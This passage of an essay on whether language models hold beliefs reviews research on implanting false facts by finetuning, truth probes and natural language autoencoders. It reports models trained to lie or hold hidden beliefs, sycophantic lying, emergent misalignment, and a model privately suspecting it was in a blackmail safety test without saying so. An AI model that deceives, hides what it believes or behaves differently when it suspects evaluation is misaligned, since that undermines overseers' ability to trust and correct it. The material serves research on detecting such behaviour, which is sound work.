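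A key-value memory would explain the pattern. If the key is the person's name and the value includes the piece of music, then a question that starts with the piece supplies the wrong key. On this explanation, what training stored was a one-way link from A to B. We wouldn't ordinarily say that someone believed Ann was Tom's mother if they had no idea who Ann's son was. (People also recall some things better in one direction, such as the alphabet, but most can work out the other direction when asked.)

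### Facts that go in through training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare editing with other ways of changing what a model takes to be true. They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and tested how deeply the model believed each one. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, contradicted minor news stories or technical knowledge. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

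They compared three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that, like ROME, rewrites an association between a subject and an object. Because their facts were detailed stories, they had to break each into many one-sentence edits. The third method, *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), trains the model further on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. They used 40,000 of these for each fact and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents.

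Slocum and colleagues define the depth of a belief by how widely the model uses it, how well it holds up when challenged, and how closely the model's internal states resemble those for ordinary knowledge. One false fact they tested was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how widely the model used it, they asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

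Editing did badly on these tests, and making more edits for each claim didn't consistently help. This is evidence against the idea, encouraged by ROME's success with paraphrases, that changing an association is enough to change a belief. Prompting and SDF both led the model to use most of the facts in its work and in reasoning several steps removed from them. SDF training was entirely in English, but its effects were just as strong for questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

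The researchers challenged both prompted and SDF models on the false facts. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models mostly kept it unless it was one of the least plausible. Longer reasoning also made almost no difference. When the researchers used SDF on Qwen3-32B and made it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

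Prompted models therefore look much like the client in Bratman's builder example, who plans around a figure without believing it. Some SDF models were harder to classify. The model trained on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Dispositionalists can call this in-between belief. Representationalists have to explain why a state with that content guides one task and not the other.

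The internal tests gave mixed results. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether prompting or SDF had implanted them, so the probes barely distinguished facts a model would soon abandon from facts it would defend. Slocum and colleagues devised a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to see whether it could classify the last. This probe identified most of the false facts as false. With SDF, it failed to identify any of those about events after the training data ended, and it missed three of the five about earlier events.

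A probe that identifies a false fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording. The conclusion that prompted models "know" the facts are false therefore rests mainly on how they behaved under pressure.

Further experiments suggest that training worked better than editing because it made the model use the fact in many different settings. When the researchers made the documents more varied without adding more of them, the model used the fact much better in indirect reasoning, while its answers to direct questions hardly changed. The size of the change to the weights seems to matter less. The researchers normally trained the model by adding matrices of rank 64 to its weights, but matrices of rank 1, the simplest kind of change and the kind ROME makes to a single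 matrix, also worked after ten passes through the documents.

How a statement is presented in training also affects whether a model believes it. Labelling every document as false reduced belief only in the least plausible facts. But a model trained on conversations in which it was told to *pretend* that a fact was true did not believe the fact afterwards.

Implanting one fact can also change how a model treats unrelated subjects, which partly supports the view that networks hold their information as a whole. SDF models sometimes brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. One that had learned false details about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web documents into the training data reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a special marker. *What happens when you train models on false facts*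 reports effects on unrelated statements, using a measure on which true statements should score near 1 and false ones near 0. In a model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary true statements averaged 0.90 before training. After SDF on a single false fact, the average fell to between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the fact. Common sense allows Henry to lose one belief and keep all the others, but these methods don't yet make such isolated changes.

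### Facts that stay in the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and tested the model on facts that weren't in the training documents. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

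On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers while it produced its answer. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model the measurements for false and true facts in the tag were similar. The trained model also remained better than SDF models at telling real things from invented ones. However, it was easier to argue out of its beliefs than an SDF model. A further round of training rewarded it for not mentioning the tag, which makes its later scores harder to interpret.

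This revises the finding that prompting produces only shallow belief, since the depth of belief now seems to depend on how the model has learned to treat its prompt. It also makes it harder to say where the belief is. With the training settings used, taking the fact out of the tag left the model no more inclined to believe it than before training. The weights contain a general tendency to treat tagged statements as true, and the prompt supplies the particular statement. A search for that statement in the weights would find nothing, although the model uses it during the conversation much as it uses an implanted fact.

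### A common cause behind many answers

Even if a fact need not have a place of its own, knowing it may involve more than giving the right answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) looks to the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 work on neural networks for a middle position between explicit knowledge, such as a sentence stored in a database, and mere conformity to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about pointy ears and to one about slit pupils, and its answers to those pictures wouldn't show which rule, if either, guides it.

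Davies's *tacit knowledge* lies between them. It requires that the system's inputs and outputs have meanings and, most importantly, that answers with a common meaning have a common cause. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". If the same component leads from both to "Paris", changing that component should change both answers. If the network has memorised each prompt separately, changing one answer should not affect the other. Intervention can therefore distinguish two systems that answer every question identically. Dennett's notion of tacit representation does not explicitly require a common cause.

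Davies also required the inputs to share a property that activates the common cause, and he thought that networks with distributed representations would fail this condition. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" might differ from the one in "a cup of coffee", so nothing would guarantee that the network processed them in the same way. Budding replies that similar vectors are enough, because a language model places words with similar meanings close together. A given token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, so this weaker condition is needed for paraphrases that use different words rather than for repeated words.

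Budding's evidence for a common cause comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues, in which one edit changed the answers to many paraphrases. She calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, and mentions doubts raised by Hase and colleagues. Those doubts extend beyond which layer to edit, because an edit that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome creates a common cause for the *new* answers. This shows that the model's answers can have a common cause, but not that the original answers had one. A better test would be to disable a component without inserting anything and see whether the model loses all the original answers together.

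Tacit knowledge is still a middle way between a disposition and a stored sentence. It requires related answers to have a common cause, so Block's lookup table would fail the test however good its answers were. But that cause can extend over many weights and needn't have parts that correspond to "Paris" and "France". This also fits a plausible reply to Ramsey and colleagues, that a network's states can have separate effects without having separate locations.

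How close tacit knowledge comes to belief depends on how many answers share a common cause. If the reversal curse reflects one-way links, a model's answers about where the Eiffel Tower is may have one common cause, while its answers about which tower is in Paris have a different one or none. The model would then tacitly know a rule that leads from the tower to the city, which is less than believing that the tower is in Paris. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge should be called knowledge, and notes that philosophers have distinguished it from belief because it works only in specific circumstances. AlphaEdit's failures suggest that a common cause for answers to a few paraphrases can have the same limitation.

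SDF models would be a good place to look for a broader one. Researchers could take a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, suppress one candidate state, and see whether the recipe, the oven code and the maintenance estimate all go back to being based on 350°F. If each answer needed its own intervention, the model would have the dispositions of a believer, but those dispositions would not share a single cause.

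## Is there one internal mark of what a model takes to be true?

Even if suppressing one state changed the recipe, the oven code and the maintenance estimate together, that state might concern only baking. Many researchers have looked for something more general, a truth direction, along which the activations for true and false statements separate whatever their subject. If a model had one, an investigator could use it to check what the model takes to be true on any subject, including whether its target is real.

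To build a truth probe, researchers start with statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "Indium has the symbol As" (false). They run the model on each statement separately and save the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, since the activations for earlier words can't reflect how the sentence ends. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

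$$w = \bar a_{\text{true}} - \bar a_{\text{false}}$$

A new statement with activation $a$ gets the score $w\cdot(a-\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the average over all the statements, and a positive score counts as "true". The other common method, logistic regression, turns the same kind of score into a probability,

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(a-\bar a)}}$$

and adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels. Both methods pick up anything that differs between the true and false statements on the list, whether or not it is truth.

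Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

The early results were encouraging. The probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 were fairly accurate even on a subject missing from their training data. Burns and colleagues had shown that researchers could do without true/false labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of statements that can't both be true and looks for a direction in the model's activations that classifies one as true and the other as false.

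But such probes do badly on negated sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that they can do worse than guessing. At one layer, probes trained on other subjects classified 82% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 57%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data. But a probe that had learned nothing relevant to negations should get about half of them right, so the 37% needs further explanation.

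### Why "not" reverses the verdict

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found one. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one containing "not". After subtracting the average activation for each set of statements, they approximated what remained with two directions:

$$a = \tau g + \tau p\, q$$

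The direction $g$ points from false to true for every statement. The direction $q$ does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones it points the other way, from true to false. Equivalently, $q$ corresponds to $\tau p$, the truth value the sentence would have without the "not". For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true ($\tau = 1$) and negated ($p = -1$), so $\tau p = -1$, which is the truth value of "Paris is in Australia".

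Suppose that $g$ and $q$ are at right angles. True affirmative statements have the activation $g+q$ and false ones have $-(g+q)$, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $g+q$. Its score for a negated statement is

$$\tau(g-q)\cdot(g+q) = \tau\left(|g|^2-|q|^2\right)$$

With $|g| = 1$ and $|q| = 1.5$, that is $-1.25\tau$, so the probe classifies true negations as false and false ones as true. For affirmative statements the score is $3.25\tau$, so testing on them alone would not reveal the error. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the contributions from $q$ cancel and the probe learns $g$, which works for both.

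When Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement and tested on a topic they had left out, their method and ordinary logistic regression each got about 94% right, compared with 82% for contrast-consistent search. Their method did better than logistic regression on lies that Llama 3 8B told in role-play, such as an estate agent's denial that a house has termites (95% against 79%). It got only 75% right on statements joined with "and" or "or". When they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the model had further marks of truth specific to that topic.

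The two directions also change in importance from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation each accounts for in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $q$ accounted for about 38% and $g$ for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, and $g$ accounted for more in the middle layers. The formula implies that a probe trained on affirmative statements should label negated ones backwards where $q$ is larger and correctly where $g$ is larger. Roughly as predicted, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, then began to work on them in the middle layers.

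This looks like a calculation in progress. The model seems to first represent whether Paris and Australia are associated, then process "not" a few layers later. Someone who probed only layer 12 would see an intermediate step and might report a two-dimensional representation of truth as a fixed property of the model.

### One direction or many?

Besides negation, statements can differ in the type of truth they involve. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five types in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and whether an action is ethical. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others and also worked on several existing tests of dishonesty.

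The probes failed in two situations, with an AUROC of about 0.55 in each, barely better than guessing. In the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, the researchers counted this as sycophantic lying. In the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on the second situation had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

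A probe trained on all the data together did well in every domain. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that the model has general truth directions that the narrower probes had missed. One direction does separate true from false in every domain, but it need not be a single mark of truth. Suppose that ordinary facts had the mark $u_1$ and sycophantic answers had a mark $u_2$ at right angles to it. A probe pointing along $u_1+u_2$ would score $\tau|u_1|^2$ on the facts and $\tau|u_2|^2$ on the sycophantic answers. It would classify both correctly, although the model had no general mark of truth. Ying and colleagues suggest something similar as a possible reason why their general direction was no use for steering. Transfer to a domain that was not in the training data is therefore better evidence of a shared mark, and sycophancy differs from the other domains on that test.

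To find out how much the domains share, they used concept erasure, which removes from the activations whatever a probe relies on. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until they had five directions that worked across a fairly wide range of domains. After also deleting directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but performed near chance in the rest. In a separate test, they erased everything that linearly predicted one type of truth. Probes for other types still worked perfectly on their own data but no longer transferred to certain domains. Llama therefore seems to have many overlapping marks of truth, some broad and some narrow.

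Later training also affects how a model's representations of different kinds of truth overlap. Probes for ordinary truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in Llama 3.3 70B before its developers trained it to be an assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. This could help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than the models they come from, though a difference in geometry doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

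### Statements that need working out

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to check. One of their tasks used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

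The cities come from the same set as those in the simple statements, so missing knowledge probably isn't the reason. The model may not have finished counting by the time it reaches the full stop, so there may be no clear true-or-false signal for a probe to detect. The harder sentences are also longer, and the researchers couldn't rule out length as a cause. The models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do more of the counting in a single pass.

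The best truth direction also changed when the researchers asked the model for a verdict. With "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, it was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions. Some probes also transferred better with the question. One trained on two-step arithmetic was weak on simple facts when the model just read the sentences, but reached 0.96 when the model was asked to judge them. A model may represent a sentence's truth differently when it only has to continue the text.

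### What context does to the direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how added text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, changes a model's "truth vector", the difference between its activations for a true and a false answer. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the truth vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. They became more closely aligned in the middle layers but never coincided.

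Text that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector most. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant or meaningless text did. Agreeing text had no such consistent effect. Context usually made the vector longer too. On a measure where 1 means no change, Llama's vector averaged 1.34 with agreeing text and 1.20 with contradicting text, though Mistral's fell to 0.85 on one set of political claims. A probe fitted without context picks up only the part of the new vector that lies along the probe's direction, so at an angle of 60 degrees it would lose half the separation.

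The researchers told the model to support each statement in one run and reject it in the other. The two runs therefore differ in which answer the model was about to give, and the vector behind these results could reflect that difference as much as truth.

A conversation can also reverse a probe's scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, then told the model it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. After this, false answers scored higher than true ones. The direction might have tracked whichever answer the model treated as called for, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data.

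The new direction still scored answers correctly on opposite day, but it reversed in longer conversations. After the researchers replayed a scripted chat in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and described itself as a god, false answers about chakras scored as factual, while scores for basic science hardly changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had little effect. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief. If so, the direction tracks what is true according to the speaker the model is playing, at least on the subject of the conversation.

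### What else could a probe be tracking?

A probe that separates true from false statements might be responding to their wording, how likely they are as text, common opinion, or what the model is about to say. Researchers can test each possibility with cases where responding to that factor would give a different result from responding to truth.

Wording is the easiest explanation to rule out. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that see only the words. After training on comparisons of numbers, the word-based classifier scored 0.49 on statements about what Spanish words mean, while probes of two Llama models scored 0.97. The probes did worse when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", scoring 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one. The smaller model's probe was therefore almost always wrong, much as probes are with "not".

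Truth is harder to separate from what the model is supposed to say, because the two never differ in ordinary training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated them with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with the ally then ranked true and false almost exactly backwards on conversations with the rival (AUROC 0.006), as if the model had reversed its internal representation of truth. But a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

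With the ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those cases could be tracking either. With the rival they are always opposite, so a score of 0.006 for truth is also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The experiment shows that a truth probe's failure on a deceptive model isn't evidence that the model's internal state no longer carries the true value. It doesn't establish that the model had a belief about that value, because the second probe had about twice as much training data and may have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt.

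*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests whether probes meant to detect truth instead track likelihood, a character's beliefs, or compliance with instructions. In the first test, the model saw examples answered wrongly under a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made false answers more likely. In the second, it played someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but it wasn't told to say so. The third asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts along with answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. This is an improvement, but the new probe could still be tracking some other property that the tests didn't cover.

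Tests on settled facts can't show whether a direction tracks truth or common opinion, because the two agree there, but researchers can change what the model has learned. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers fitted the general direction from Bürger and colleagues once, on Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model. It still separated ordinary true and false statements, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. The versions had learned conflicting sets of claims, and in each version the direction gave higher scores to the set that version had learned. When the researchers negated the claims, scores fell for a version's own set and rose for the rival sets in all 12 cases they could test. Conflicting claims can't all be true or all be common opinion, so the direction seems to follow what each version has come to accept. But further training also makes the learned claims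 more likely as text, so the direction could instead be tracking likelihood.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used historical characters to separate what a model says from what a probe detects. They compared falsehoods that a character such as Darwin would have accepted, like the existence of a luminiferous aether, with falsehoods on similar topics that he would have rejected. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character raised the score of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05. The model asserted these falsehoods fluently but defended them 14% of the time when challenged.

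They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. This raised the probe scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims they challenged. Among the historical characters, statements with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge. About 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average score survived, compared with 27% of those one above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it suggests that the probe detects some of the model's commitment to a claim as well as its willingness to state it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe could still be partly detecting coherence or likelihood. A more thorough method of character training made Llama defend 62% of the accepted falsehoods but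 raised their scores by only 0.12, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a model will back down.

Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes barely distinguished prompted facts from trained ones. The difference was clearer after they told the model that it had been trained on false facts and should examine its beliefs, because the scores for prompted facts then fell further than those for trained facts. Comparing probe readings from before and after a challenge may therefore be better evidence of belief than a single reading, and would also help distinguish belief from acceptance.

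These uncertainties matter a great deal for detecting lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 models told to lie and on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he verified in their written reasoning. In the first group, the detectors did better on more capable models, but detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the second group. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception.

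### Does the model use a truth direction?

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether a truth direction affects a model's output by changing the model's activations. According to the research institute IAIFI, these changes made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, and directions found by difference of means affected the output more than those found by other methods. The direction that best predicts the labels may not be the one that most affects the output.

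*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that moving a premise's representation along a truth direction affected the conclusion's position along the same direction. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. But text irrelevant to the conclusion often changed the conclusion's position too.

The evidence is weakest for the most general directions. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of an incorrect one. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have been a poor choice for factual questions because it had been fitted partly on sycophantic answers. Still, the results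 are consistent with a general probe adding together several marks that the model uses separately. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, steering in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Most of these intervention studies measure how a model judges statements or answers questions. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires more. In the umbrella example, researchers would have to change the model's verdict on one claim without changing its others, and find that its advice changes to match.

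## Can activations be read as sentences?

A truth probe scores only statements that someone has thought to test. An investigator who wants to know why a model suddenly answered in Russian may not know which statements to try, and would rather have a plain-English description of the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how a team at Anthropic trained language models to write such descriptions. The results look much like the thought log that Chalmers hoped for.

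### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives one activation vector, from a middle or late layer, in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *activation reconstructor* predicts the original vector from those paragraphs alone. A sparse autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds an activation, but its compressed form is a list of feature strengths instead of English text.

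Write $h$ for an activation, scaled to length 1, and $z$ for the text about it. Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the vector as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, as training makes it more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors. The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained,

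$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A copy of the model that hasn't been trained for this task writes nonsense when given a middle-layer vector in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both parts on these guesses brought the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

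The loss doesn't require the text to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" for every activation about Korean history and the reconstructor learned this code, the error could be small. Something similar happened in early runs that skipped Claude's guesses, when some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers checked the finished version for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. This doesn't show that the explanations are true, because a consistent mistake would also survive these changes.

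### Rabbits, mice and Russian

When Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it ended with a starving rabbit. The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

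$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, though, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

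Adding a vector built from text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment, where they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and, at a single token in the instructions, steered the model with the difference between the vectors built from the original and edited versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's "latent belief about the situation".

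The experiment comes close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, since changing what seems to be one belief changed the model's choice accordingly. However, the original behaviour was fragile. It depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The Russian replies came from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the user mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the explanations named the eventual language well before the reply began and rarely named any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English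 with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is probably the best evidence that NLAs are useful, because the researchers could check for those pairs without relying on the NLA.

### False details

The explanations also contain false claims. One explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To study such errors, the team ran the NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model split the explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly gave the subject as the Joseon dynasty's records, but it also named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

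General claims were plausible much more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the MATS research programme, cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be a useful check on any single claim. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved.

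The MATS researchers tested how loosely reconstruction and truth are connected. They trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For a second NLA, they told Claude to make every statement in its initial guesses false.

| | Usual guesses | False guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

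The NLA that began with falsehoods rebuilt the activations almost as well as the other one, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. This may be partly because Claude quoted the last word of each snippet correctly even when it made everything else up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary regularly with the text, which would let the reconstructor learn to decode them.

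Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 steps. It took up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, since it was the same for all of them. A falsehood that varies with the text can help, and the loss doesn't penalize it for being false. Opus 4.6's NLA is much more truthful than Qwen's despite a lower FVE of 0.61, which shows that a high FVE doesn't guarantee truth and suggests that the problem may be less severe in larger models.

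*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes rewarding the verbalizer for claims that pass a fact-check, and reports fewer false claims in one model. This can work for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but nobody has known correct answers against which to check claims about what the model is thinking.

### "Believed, but did not say"

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for suspicions that the model didn't voice. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. But one NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

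To measure how often such remarks occur, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from every response. They counted a response as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the 50 explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Ten of the 16 tests had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

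A response counts as flagged if any one of its 50 explanations is flagged, so the rates are sensitive to rare errors. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would be flagged, since $1-0.999^{50}\approx 0.05$. The low rate on real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that in ordinary text, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test. The researchers also warn that the rates aren't levels of confidence, so 26% doesn't mean that the model thought a test 26% likely. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

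The paper's abstract describes these as cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Later, the researchers explain they can't check the NLA against the truth because the model's underlying beliefs are "unobservable". Both statements can be true, since people often infer things they can't observe, but whether the word "believed" is justified then depends on how good the inference is.

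To support this, the researchers varied conditions that should raise or lower the model's awareness of being tested. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from representations of being tested, and had Claude rewrite test questions to look more natural. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness rose and fell as they expected, although several differences after rewriting were small enough to be due to chance.

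These results could also have arisen if the activations encoded only that the text is formatted like an exam question, and the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, inferred that this is a test. Rewriting the chemistry question would then reduce mentions of testing even if the original model had never suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains, but think it has less scope to do so because it sees one vector rather than the whole conversation. Some of the explanations they counted as showing awareness, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", only classify the text, which a model could do without believing that it is being tested.

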